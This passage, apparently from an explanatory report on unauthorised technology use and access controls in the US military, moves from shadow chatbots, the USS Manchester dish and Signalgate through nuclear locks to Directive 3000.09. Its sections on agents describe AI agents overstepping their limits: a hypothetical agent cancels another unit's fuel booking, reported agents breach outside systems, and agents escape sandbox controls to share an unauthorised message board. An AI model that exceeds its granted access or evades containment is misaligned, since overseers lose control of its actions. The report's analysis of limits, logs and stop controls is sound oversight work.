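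Approved chatbots have also arrived slowly. On 9 February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its AI portal (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), but staff could not use it there until 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). During those 203 days, anyone with a phone could use the public version. Staff did have Google's Gemini, but early reviews were mixed. Some users liked it for memos and slides, while others doubted that it could do much more (BGR, *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*). One official complained that work goes far faster at home with Claude, which suggests how strong the temptation to use unapproved tools can be.

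### Leaks and missing records

A logistics officer might paste maintenance schedules, spare-parts orders and deployment dates into a public chatbot and ask which units will struggle over the next two months. Each document may be fairly harmless, but the answer is a list of the army's weakest units. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gave a similar example at a November conference that MeriTalk covered, in which an organisation had properly protected each set of data but an AI system combined them into an assessment that no single document contained. Security staff can at least restrict who sees such an assessment on a military network, whereas using a public chatbot leaves both the documents and the answer with an outside company.

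The officer then copies the answer into a briefing, and her commander holds back a battalion because of it. If the battalion was ready after all, the commander may never learn what went wrong, since the question and answer are in a private account. The officer could explain, but only by admitting that she broke the rules. For the same reason, she is unlikely to warn colleagues if she finds that the chatbot makes mistakes.

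Staff can also start using an unapproved tool without installing anything. At the same conference, Brandon Dixon of the security company Ent described a hospitality business whose human-resources staff uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta's AI. A list of approved apps goes out of date whenever a supplier adds a chatbot to one of them. Dixon and Lee both work for companies that sell security products, so they have an interest in publicising these dangers, but neither example depends on unusual technology.

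### The hidden dish on the USS Manchester

In 2023 senior enlisted sailors secretly installed a Starlink satellite dish on the USS Manchester, a small American warship, before a deployment to the western Pacific. The Navy restricts internet access at sea to save bandwidth for operations and guard against cyberattacks. The sailors wanted to scroll social media, check sports scores and watch films, according to Fortune (2024).

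The fullest account is Navy Times' *How Navy chiefs conspired to get themselves illegal warship Wi-Fi* (2024), which draws on the Navy's investigation. Grisel Marrero, the crew's senior enlisted leader, and an accomplice bought the satellite dish for $2,800. More than 15 chiefs joined the scheme, and the service cost them $1,000 a month. Marrero controlled the password and kept junior sailors off the network. When people began to ask about the network, she renamed it to look like a wireless printer, although the ship had no such printers.

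The captain, Commander Colleen Moore, first asked Marrero about the rumours in May, and Marrero denied them. Moore and her deputies searched the inside of the ship three times but did not find the dish, which was outside. During the second search the false printer appeared on their own devices, but they did not investigate it. In July Moore assured the crew that no secret network existed.

On 18 August a civilian found the dish while installing an approved satellite system. The ship's combat systems officer knew about it that day but consulted mentors and did not tell Moore, who found out from someone else six days later. Marrero gave Moore doctored usage charts before confessing on 26 August. Marrero later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty and false statements, and a court-martial also convicted her of obstructing justice and demoted her.

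The investigation called the dish a serious risk to the mission and to security. Navy Times does not report that an enemy exploited it. But Moore could not control a transmitter she didn't know about, so if she had ordered the ship to stop transmitting to avoid being located by an enemy, the dish might have gone on sending signals.

A better official connection might not have prevented this. The chiefs knew that the approved system was coming and that its installers might find their dish. They agreed to keep the dish anyway, presumably because they did not expect the Navy to let them use the new system for films.

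### Strike times on Signal

On 15 March 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth used his personal phone to tell a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, when American aircraft and missiles would strike Houthi forces in Yemen. The chat's 19 members included the editor of *The Atlantic*, whom the national security adviser had added by mistake.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that Hegseth sent the details two to four hours before the strikes. The details largely repeated an email that the commander of US Central Command had marked secret. Hegseth said he had decided they did not need to be classified, and the inspector general accepted that a defence secretary has the authority to decide this. But Pentagon rules prohibited him from sending non-public information through an unapproved app and from doing official business on a personal phone.

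Hegseth's team claimed "total exoneration" and cited his power over classification, while Democratic critics called the review "damning", according to Straight Arrow News' *‘Signalgate’ report lands today, intensifying fight over Hegseth’s messaging*. His power over classification did not make Signal an approved channel.

The inspector general concluded that the message put pilots and the mission at risk, because the Houthis could have moved or prepared their defences if they had obtained it. Hegseth denied that the details would have endangered anyone. The strikes went ahead without such a leak, partly because the journalist published nothing until nine days later.

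The chat also left anyone relying on it with an outdated schedule. About an hour before the strikes, Central Command's commander emailed an update whose times differed from those in Hegseth's Signal message.

Federal law required Defence Secretary Hegseth to forward a copy of the messages to an official account within 20 days, but he did not. By the time Pentagon staff took screenshots on 27 March, the app had automatically deleted some of them. The inspector general therefore had to use *The Atlantic*'s transcript to establish what Hegseth had told other officials about an air strike.

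Hegseth was in a secure room at his home with several approved ways to reach the others, so a shortage of official tools cannot explain this case. News From The States reports that eight officials told investigators he had created multiple Signal groups in which members allegedly discussed official business. This suggests that he used Signal out of habit more than because of an emergency.

### Contracting documents in ChatGPT

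The best-documented chatbot case comes from a civilian agency. In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, setting off several automated security warnings. Politico's *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026) cites four officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, as its sources.

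CISA confirmed that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT under a temporary exception to its block on the chatbot, according to Coyer in *Cyber Chief Turns to ChatGPT as Public AI Tools Tempt Executives*. The description of the documents, however, comes from unnamed officials. Grassley (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Gottumukkala to ask whether the reports were accurate, what the exception covered and which documents he had uploaded.

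If the exception did not cover those documents, this was unauthorised use, even though the user had permission to open the program. Grassley also asked whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to remove the files. An agency can request removal but cannot easily check that no copy remains.

### Approved chatbots and rules for generated code

The Pentagon's main answer to unapproved software is to give everyone an approved chatbot. GenAI.mil passed one million users by February 2026 and had almost 1.7 million by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, more than 2 million people used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million are "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). The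 portal's models may handle sensitive unclassified data, but not classified data.

Under stricter rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, software developers may not put non-public code, diagrams or documents into a generative AI tool unless it runs on Pentagon systems and the department has approved it. MeriTalk reports that suppliers of approved tools must promise not to train outside models on the government's data or prompts, and must let officials audit how staff use them.

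The rules also treat AI-generated code as "unverified input". A developer has to review and test it as if a person had written it, and a person must approve any change that affects security or safety. Developers remain "fully accountable" for the result (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

This is sensible, but it puts a heavy load on reviewers. If an AI tool writes 5,000 lines of code a day and a careful reviewer can check 500, the team needs ten reviewers. A manager with only two will have to slow the tool down or accept hasty reviews. A headquarters faces a similar choice when software proposes more targets than its staff can examine.

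Each software project must also record which models and versions it used. If engineers find that a model often makes a particular dangerous mistake, they can then look for that mistake in every program the model helped write. This doesn't work for code from a private chatbot account, because only the person who used the account knows where the code came from.

### Do good tools reduce unapproved use?

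Approved tools probably reduce the use of unapproved ones when people use the latter for lack of an official option, as during the pandemic. But the public evidence doesn't measure this effect. GenAI.mil's user figures show how many people use the approved portal, but those people can also use public chatbots.

The Pentagon does not have a good baseline figure for how much official business its staff conduct on unapproved messaging apps. The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended a department-wide assessment, but the office responsible for intelligence and security agreed only to a smaller one and to two questions in a future data request. Of the 48 recommendations in the seven earlier reports, 22 were still open in September 2025. The inspector general also asked the CIO to supply easy-to-use official tools, evidently expecting them to help.

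The Pentagon could test this by giving a new chatbot to half its bases three months before the rest and comparing how often people in each group visited public chatbots. Network records wouldn't show chatbot use on private phones, so it would also need an anonymous survey. It missed one chance to run such a trial on 31 August if it opened ChatGPT and Grok to everyone at once.

Even a successful trial would not mean that supplying approved tools is enough to prevent unauthorised use. Hegseth had secure alternatives, and the Manchester's chiefs wanted something the Navy did not intend to provide. In such cases a commander has to enforce the rule, which is harder when the commander's superior is breaking it.

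### How an agent can exceed its orders

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions. A chatbot might tell an officer how to order fuel, while an agent could log in and order it.

Suppose a brigade tells an agent to make sure a convoy has fuel by Friday. The agent finds that another unit has reserved the last of the depot's fuel. Its account allows it to edit any reservation, so it cancels the other unit's and books the fuel for the convoy. Nobody ordered this, and no malfunction or intent to disobey was needed. The instruction named a result without saying what was off limits, the account could change other units' bookings, and no one checked the change before it took effect. Stricter account permissions or a quick check by a person would have kept the fuel reserved for the other unit.

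Agents can exceed their orders often even if each one is very reliable. ExecutiveGov reports that GenAI.mil had more than 100,000 custom agents by July 2026. Many probably only draft text or answer questions. But if each agent took ten actions a day, and one action in a million exceeded the agent's authority, the Pentagon would have about one such incident every day. A commander may not know how many agents the staff have built, or whether one is still running after its creator has moved to another post.

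Real agents have gone much further than the fuel example. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems without permission, in incidents involving Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) and a Medicare portal, among others. In July, Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The company had presumably asked for an attack, but not on those organisations. The incidents show that skilled developers can misjudge what their own agents are able to reach, though they are not evidence that a military agent has done the same.

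### Agents on the US Army's networks

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks and attacks those of enemies, began building AI agents in April 2026 to help with both defence and attack. In October its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said it had mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He said that all the agents' work has a human in the loop for now, and that staff check the work daily, retrain the agents where necessary and plan to give them more freedom as they prove reliable.

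Eubank also said that none of the agents had "strayed" so far, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. This is encouraging, but he was describing his own programme, and he credited its tight limits for the result. An agent allowed to do very little has few opportunities to stray. A clean record also doesn't rule out rare failures, just as a few thousand test prompts can't rule out a rare refusal.

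Gradually loosening the limits makes sense, because mistakes are likely to appear while they still do little harm. But good results on one task are weak evidence about the next, especially if the next is an attack on a foreign network. Staff may also do the daily checks less carefully as the agents improve, since people who rarely find a mistake tend to stop looking.

The Army has a serious reason to want more autonomous AI. Brandon Pugh, its principal cyber adviser, asked how it could respond to thousands of automated attacks at once. Under Project Griffin, the Army wants agents that act against threats before a person can respond. Pugh said the Army's monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, already detects malicious activity about 90 per cent of the time.

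That detection rate does not measure how often the platform raises false alarms. If attacks are rare among the events it examines, false alarms could outnumber correct ones, as they can for a detector that searches for missile launchers. A person could dismiss many of the false alarms, but an agent that disconnected a computer after every alarm could cut off more harmless machines than compromised ones. The Army might accept that during a real attack, unless one of the disconnected machines was directing an air defence battery. Eubank said the Army is still deciding which actions agents may take, and whether people are ready to let them.

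### Who answers for an act that nobody chose

Under American doctrine a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility, so the brigade commander in the fuel example answers for the cancelled reservation. She has to restore the fuel, tell the other unit and suspend the agent until someone has restricted its account. Blame is harder to assign. An officer wrote the vague instruction, an administrator gave the agent too much access, and the supplier may have known that its agents tend to override obstacles. Each of them could reasonably have expected someone else to prevent the problem.

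Eubank says his command treats each agent "just like a human operator". This is a good way to decide how much access to give a new agent, but a poor guide to accountability. The Navy could question Marrero, establish that she had lied and reduce her in rank. Nobody can punish an agent, and its explanation of what it did may be wrong. Also, if one of 50 sailors misunderstands an order, the other 49 may still get it right, but 50 copies of the same agent could all make the same mistake within minutes.

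The September software rules hold developers accountable for AI-generated code, which is fair because they can read the code before using it. An officer who starts an agent may see its actions only afterwards, so she can fairly be held accountable just for how she set it up. That suggests naming one person responsible for each agent before it starts, giving that person the power to stop it, and setting a written limit on what the agent may change. If the agent exceeds that limit, investigators can ask whether the responsible person gave it access it did not need, skipped a test or ignored a warning.

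Sometimes they will find that everyone acted reasonably and the agent still did something nobody foresaw. The commander would remain responsible for repairing the damage and deciding whether to use the agent again, but punishing her would do little good. It might also discourage other commanders from reporting their agents' mistakes, just as the officer with the private chatbot account has reason to keep quiet about hers.

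## Technical and procedural controls on who may use a system

Armed forces also try to prevent people from using equipment without authority, because holding a commander responsible for a mistake does not undo it. They first did this systematically with nuclear weapons. The standard in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* is that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never problem, because measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet. For example, a lock that prevents unauthorised use can also jam when an authorised user needs the weapon.

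### Locks, pairs and genuine orders

Fred Iklé recalls in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* that until 1957 American nuclear weapons had no safety locks, and that a single airman might have had access to a weapon. Iklé studied the danger at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, and recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, Iklé (1958) also proposed locks on the weapons themselves and more use of environmental sensors. Such a sensor might keep a missile's warhead from arming until the sensor detects the acceleration of launch, then free fall, then re-entry.

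The two-person rule was the first of these controls. *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* dates it to the late 1950s and explains that firing any nuclear weapon then required two people to act at the same time. In a control centre for Minuteman missiles, each of the two officers can open only one of the two locks on the safe, and the key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. The Department of Defense also bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access, which covers secrets about how to defeat a weapon's controls, from serving on two-person teams that can reach a weapon.

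Coded locks, or permissive action links, followed in the early 1960s. President Kennedy had stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit them with locks, according to the National Security Archive. In June 1962 he ordered locks for all the weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American units. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible aims in order of technical difficulty:

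- to stop a psychotic individual
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- to stop American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or battle
- to make the weapons useless to a group or foreign power that seized them

Wiesner expected the available locks to achieve the first aim and deter unauthorised use by troops. He left the legal question aside and thought the last aim would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy chose the widest of five options, which Wiesner estimated would cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964.

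The main type of lock was electromechanical and kept the weapon inoperable until someone entered a preset code. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities, so a thief who tried one every five seconds could try them all in 14 hours. Later locks had longer codes and shut down after a few wrong attempts. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, and counts guards and procedures among them. A lock that only delays a thief is enough if it holds until guards can recapture the weapon.

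Crews also need to know that an order is genuine. Minuteman officers compare a code in the launch order with one in a sealed envelope. On American ballistic-missile submarines, a launch key is locked in a safe, and nobody aboard has the combination until it arrives with the order.

| Control | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | Use by a crew or thief without the code | Misuse by anyone who has the code |
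| Two-person rule | One person acting alone | Two people acting together |
| Authenticated order | Obedience to a forged order | Obedience to a genuine order that is a mistake |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. Wiesner replied that the locks were too simple to make the weapons less reliable, and that any headquarters able to transmit an order to fire could also transmit the code. He added that, if necessary, the American officer guarding a weapon could hold the code himself, leaving the weapon as ready as it had been without a lock. The same type of lock could therefore leave control with the President or with a junior officer, depending on who had the code.

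### Orders and zones for conventional weapons

Most conventional weapons have no coded lock, so an air-defence crew under "weapons hold" could physically fire at any time. Commanders rely on the crew to receive the order and obey it. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (*JP 3-01*), the American joint manual, makes "weapons tight" the normal status and lets commanders set different statuses for different weapons, areas and kinds of target. For example, a battery could be free to fire at ballistic missiles but need positive identification before firing at aircraft. US forces generally announce these statuses by voice and text chat, so a crew whose radio fails may be following an outdated status.

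The manual has two orders for stopping fire. "Cease fire" tells a crew to stop firing at a particular target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to stop missiles in flight, if technically possible. A commander who learns after launch that the target is an airliner needs to order "hold fire", and needs a missile that can be stopped in flight.

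Airspace control orders limit where a crew may fire. In an example from the US Air Force, such an order gives a base commander authority to use the base's own weapons inside its defence zone. Aircraft entering the zone must follow set procedures for identification friend or foe, in which a radio signal prompts an aircraft's transponder to send a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend, but an aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, a civilian aircraft or a friend with a broken transponder, as the British Tornado probably was in 2003. A closed zone helps because it contains fewer innocent aircraft. The FAA says the prohibited areas over the Navy's submarine bases make potentially hostile aircraft easier to identify.

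Designers can also build limits into the weapon. Some American landmines destroy themselves after a preset time, and the counter-drone laser involved in the El Paso closure has an automatic shut-off. Such limits work even when nobody can reach the weapon, but they depend on the weapon's sensors. If an enemy feeds a drone false navigation signals, the drone may leave its permitted area while calculating that it is still inside.

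### Who can open what

Role-based access control, the software equivalent of a coded lock, gives each account only the data and functions its holder's job requires. An early version of the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, lacked it. Anduril, which was building the system with Palantir and others, had announced a working prototype eight weeks after winning the contract. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) describes an Army memo of 5 September 2025, which warned that any authorised user could reach all applications and data regardless of clearance, and that the system did not log what users did. The prototype also ran third-party applications that the Army had not checked for security, one of which had 25 serious flaws in its code.

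Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer said the Army had resolved the problems (Collins, 2025). An Army official said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that, by August 2026, every new application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use. Scans can find flaws in an application, but access rules are needed to stop a supply clerk from opening a target file, and a log is needed to detect the attempt.

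An AI assistant can undermine access rules if it has wider access than the person using it. For example, a clerk who cannot open a target file can ask the assistant to summarise it. The assistant should therefore search only the files its user may open. This restriction does not cover conclusions that are more sensitive than any of their sources, such as the list of an army's weakest units in the example MeriTalk reported, so the system would also have to check the sensitivity of each answer before displaying it.

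Requiring one person to nominate a target and another to approve it applies the two-person rule to targeting. Staff who use Maven already work this way, and software can enforce the separation by blocking any one account from doing both. A second copy of the model that nominated a target would be a poor approver because it is likely to make the same mistakes.

### Limits, logs and a way to stop

Army Cyber Command says it already limits what its agents can access. They began in a sandbox, a test environment isolated from working systems, and later moved onto the Army's part of the Pentagon network, according to The Vanguard USA.

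A sandbox protects other systems only if the agent cannot get out. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and reached Hugging Face's systems. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them shared an unauthorised message board, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. Testing the agents one at a time could not have revealed what they would do together.

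A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency proposes a tighter limit in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. A general model might organise the work, but narrow tools, each tested and accredited for one function, would carry it out. The agent in the earlier example, which takes another unit's fuel, would have a tool for booking unreserved fuel but none for cancelling reservations. But it could not help in an emergency that nobody had built a tool for.

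People behave more carefully if they expect someone to read the logs, although logs do not prevent misuse directly. To reconstruct a strike, investigators need to know what the system displayed, how old its data were, who changed the file and who approved it. A record of the final approval alone would not show whether the approver had seen a warning. The NGC2 prototype shows that even basic logging can be missing from a system soldiers are already testing. Maven reportedly tags its data, though that does not establish how fully it records users' decisions.

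Monitoring after deployment is also uncertain. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, in which officials from three of ten military AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten are a small sample of more than 300. CSET proposes that each unit using AI appoint an officer to record system flaws and users' mistakes, and that operators pass an exam before taking part in lethal operations.

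An operator must also be able to enforce an order to stop by cutting off an agent's accounts and connections, since the agent may otherwise keep using its tools. Homeland Security News Wire carries a proposal for "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders a whole team of agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. The drill should also examine unfinished work, because an agent that stops after cancelling one unit's fuel booking but before making another's may leave both units without fuel.

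A stop control is dangerous if the wrong person can use it. In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon feared that a supplier might have such a control, though Anthropic could not switch off an installed model. iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, was also alarmed that some AI contracts for commands responsible for air operations barred even planning an operation that might lead to an attack. Worry about outside control is not new; Pakistani officials once feared that American locks for their nuclear weapons would contain a hidden "kill switch". The commander who answers for an AI agent should hold its stop control, along with a deputy in case the commander cannot be reached.

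### How many approvals are enough

If a weapon needs five approvals and each approver is available 99 per cent of the time, all five are available about 95 per cent of the time (0.99⁵), so the weapon is unusable about one time in 20. Extra approvers also catch more improper uses. If each approver independently misses 10 per cent of them, two together miss 1 per cent.

| Approvals needed | Time the weapon is usable | Improper uses missed |
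|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 1% |
| 3 | 97.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 0.001% |

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are improper, and that a single approver lets about one of them through and blocks about 10 proper requests by being unavailable. A second approver stops an average of 0.9 more improper requests but blocks about 10 more proper ones. The second approver is worthwhile if an improper use is at least 11 times as bad as a blocked proper one. A third is worthwhile only if an improper use is more than 100 times as bad, which is easily true of an unauthorised nuclear detonation but not of an improper order for spare parts.

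A second approver adds much less protection if both approvers rely on the same wrong data. Suppose each approver misses 10 per cent of improper uses, and eight of every ten misses come from outdated entries in a database that both use. Together they would miss about 8 per cent of improper uses, instead of the 1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. At Minab, another approval based on the same outdated database would have added little. Approvers are also not independent if they check less carefully because they expect a colleague to check.

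A shared weakness has the opposite effect on availability. If the five approvers are out of reach only when their common network fails, the weapon is usable 99 per cent of the time rather than 95. Commanders can also give each approver an equally available deputy, which raises the figure from 95 to 99.95 per cent if absences are independent. But ten people rather than five can then give an approval, so an enemy has more people to deceive or bribe.

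Approvals also take time. If five approvals are given in sequence and each takes four minutes, a missile launcher that stays in place for 20 minutes will be leaving when the last approval arrives. Requesting all five at once cuts the wait to the time the slowest approval takes, but no approver can then consider a doubt that another has raised.

### When the controls work but the decision is wrong

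Access controls can verify that a person is authorised to use a system, but they cannot verify that person's judgement. In the 1970s Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him in 1975. Launch codes could prove that an order came from the President, but not that he was sane. Similarly, even perfect access controls on an AI system would not stop an authorised officer from approving a school as a target.

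People also get round controls that slow urgent work. Bruce Blair, a nuclear safety expert, said that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command kept all the Minuteman missile codes set to eight zeros until 1977 because it worried that the codes might be unavailable in a crisis. If so, the locks worked but gave almost no protection. The Air Force later denied to Congress that anyone had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

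Commanders at Minab reportedly bypassed software warnings for a similar reason. Software that blocked the action after every warning would prevent this, but a false warning could then stop an urgent strike. A compromise is to let an officer override the warning by giving a written reason, which goes immediately to a superior. An officer in a hurry might still make the wrong choice, but a superior who received 50 overrides a day would know that the check was too slow, that most of the warnings were false, or that staff were ignoring them.

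### Local authority and tight control

Predelegation deliberately removes a control by giving subordinates authority in advance to act without asking if certain conditions arise. *JP 3-01* recommends it for defence against ballistic missiles, whose short flight times leave little time to consult, and says that authority to engage them should go to the lowest practical level. Defence of the US homeland against such missiles is an exception, because it requires specific direction from someone to whom the President has delegated the power. For air and missile defence generally, the manual advises a control centre to keep the authority to engage, rather than delegate it, if it can manage the battle adequately.

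Jamming strengthens the case for local authority. If a battery can fire only with permission from headquarters, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the radio link, and has a strong reason to do so first. A local commander may also see things that headquarters cannot, such as a missile that headquarters' radar has missed.

But local commanders may not know about friendly aircraft or negotiations elsewhere, and some mistakes are irreversible. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses a formal red line. In 1963, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, wanted to end such delegation. According to Common Dreams (2014), he pointed to two air crashes in which only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented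 a nuclear explosion. The crashes are better evidence for safer wiring than for central control, because neither involved a decision to use a weapon.

The argument for delegation is strongest when waiting would be fatal and a mistaken shot would do little harm. This is usually true of missile defence, because an interceptor fired at a false alarm may hit nothing. In 2003, however, a Patriot battery responding to a false alarm killed an American pilot. Commanders can reduce this danger by limiting delegated authority to one kind of target, in one area and for a limited time. *JP 3-01* says that when authority passes temporarily to another unit, both units and their subordinates should acknowledge the change. Otherwise, both units or neither may think they are in charge.

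Commanders also have to decide in advance what an automated system should do if it loses contact. A nuclear weapon with a coded lock stays locked. The Soviet Union chose the opposite with Perimeter, a system that can pass on launch orders if its sensors detect a nuclear strike that has destroyed the leadership. With less dangerous systems, commanders can choose for each task. A surveillance drone can fly home, while a drone defending a base might continue for ten minutes inside its defence zone.

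An AI agent with permission to disconnect suspect computers also has predelegated authority. A captain with the same permission might notice that an apparent attack is a colleague's exercise and telephone someone, whereas an agent may simply apply the conditions of its permission as written. When deciding which actions its agents may take, the Army plans to start with its own part of the network, where it can more easily restore a computer after an agent's mistake.

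## Laws, directives and oversight of national security AI

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, exempts cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles and any autonomous system that is not a weapon. It would therefore not apply to an AI agent that the US Army let disconnect suspect computers. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the version of the directive that the deputy defence secretary approved that year. The Pentagon can rewrite it because it is an order, not an act of Congress. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite in NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in national security agencies.

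### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the 2023 revision missed a chance to make the directive clearer. Both arguments have merit. A rule that an officer must study every target for five minutes would make sense for a parked truck, but it would prevent a ship with ten seconds to stop a missile from defending itself. But it is hard to prove that anyone has broken such a vague standard, and the Pentagon could have set different minimums for different tasks.

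Other requirements are more precise. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. For example, a drone sent to search one valley for 20 minutes must not follow a tank into the next. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The controls must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. Clearer controls might have saved the American pilot killed by a Patriot battery in April 2003, when an officer readied the launchers without realising that the computer would then fire.

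Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the research chief for the first approval and the acquisition chief for the second. A weapon needs new approvals if a change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings takes it outside what the officials approved. Laboratory work and field experiments can begin without approval, and the deputy secretary of defense may waive either approval "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

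The directive does not ban any particular weapon. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias and worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told reporters this at the time, according to a separate Breaking Defense (2023) article. The reviews can therefore stop a dangerous weapon only if senior officials are willing to refuse one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss its reviews of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials have ever refused one.

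| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need the senior approvals? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that selects and attacks its own targets | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that can attack only what an operator has selected | Yes | No |
| Supervised weapon that defends a base or ship against missiles | Yes | No |
| Autonomous jammer used against equipment | Yes | No |
| AI agent that acts on computer networks | No | No |
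| Software that proposes targets for a person to approve | Not on the usual reading | No |

The exemption for defensive weapons seems to cover batteries like the Patriots of 2003, which caused some of the best-documented accidents with automated weapons. The speed of a missile attack does not justify the exemption, because the approval it waives, from three officials in Washington, comes before troops receive the weapon. A better argument is that armed forces have decades of experience with such weapons, which mostly aim at missiles rather than people. Exempt weapons must still pass the directive's tests and the normal approvals for buying weapons.

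### Software that proposes targets

The senior officials would have to approve a small drone that chose its own targets, but not the Maven Smart System. CSIS points out that people still apply the directive's definition only to drones and munitions. CSIS's own broader definition would cover some command software but not Maven, because an officer approves the targets that Maven proposes.

AI agents make the boundary harder to draw. Just Security describes "agentic warfare", an idea promoted by the American company Scale AI, in which agents would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. An agent might find a launcher, move a drone into range, prepare the strike and ask an officer to press a button. The officer would make the final decision, but the agent would have made most of the decisions leading to it. Just Security says it is unclear how the Pentagon's definitions would classify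 such a system.

If the directive covered everything that influences a strike, the officials would have to review even weather forecasts and fuel calculators, and would soon approve most of them without checking them. A narrower rule could cover software that nominates or ranks people and places to attack. Before a headquarters used such software, someone would have to test its accuracy in the region where it would be used and decide how many targets the staff could properly review in a day.

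The Pentagon's targeting doctrine is moving towards greater autonomy. Senior officers approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg later obtained a copy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that, according to the doctrine, people initiate actions in current systems, but in future systems AI could initiate them while people monitor. The doctrine warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide any. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true of current practice, but the doctrine says that US forces may have to adopt completely autonomous systems in the future.

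In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of AI. This is consistent with long-standing doctrine on command, but it also makes an operator answerable for relying on a targeting tool that the directive did not require any senior official to review.

### Has the Pentagon updated the directive?

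NSPM-11 gave Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days from 5 June to update the directive, so he had until 3 September. It is unclear whether he met the deadline or what he changed. KJZZ's late-October report on the Pentagon's AI guidelines does not mention a new version, but the report was not about the directive, so this is only weak evidence of a delay. The Pentagon could also have issued the update without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Under the defence authorisation act for 2024, it must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members of Congress should know of any update.

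One week after Trump signed the memorandum, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the update would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by decision-support software. Gallego (2026) also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the country would expel American forces. This is a good reason to test weapons against deception as well as ordinary faults, because an enemy could learn how to make a drone hit the wrong building every time, even if its normal error rate, such as once in 1,000 attacks, may seem acceptable.

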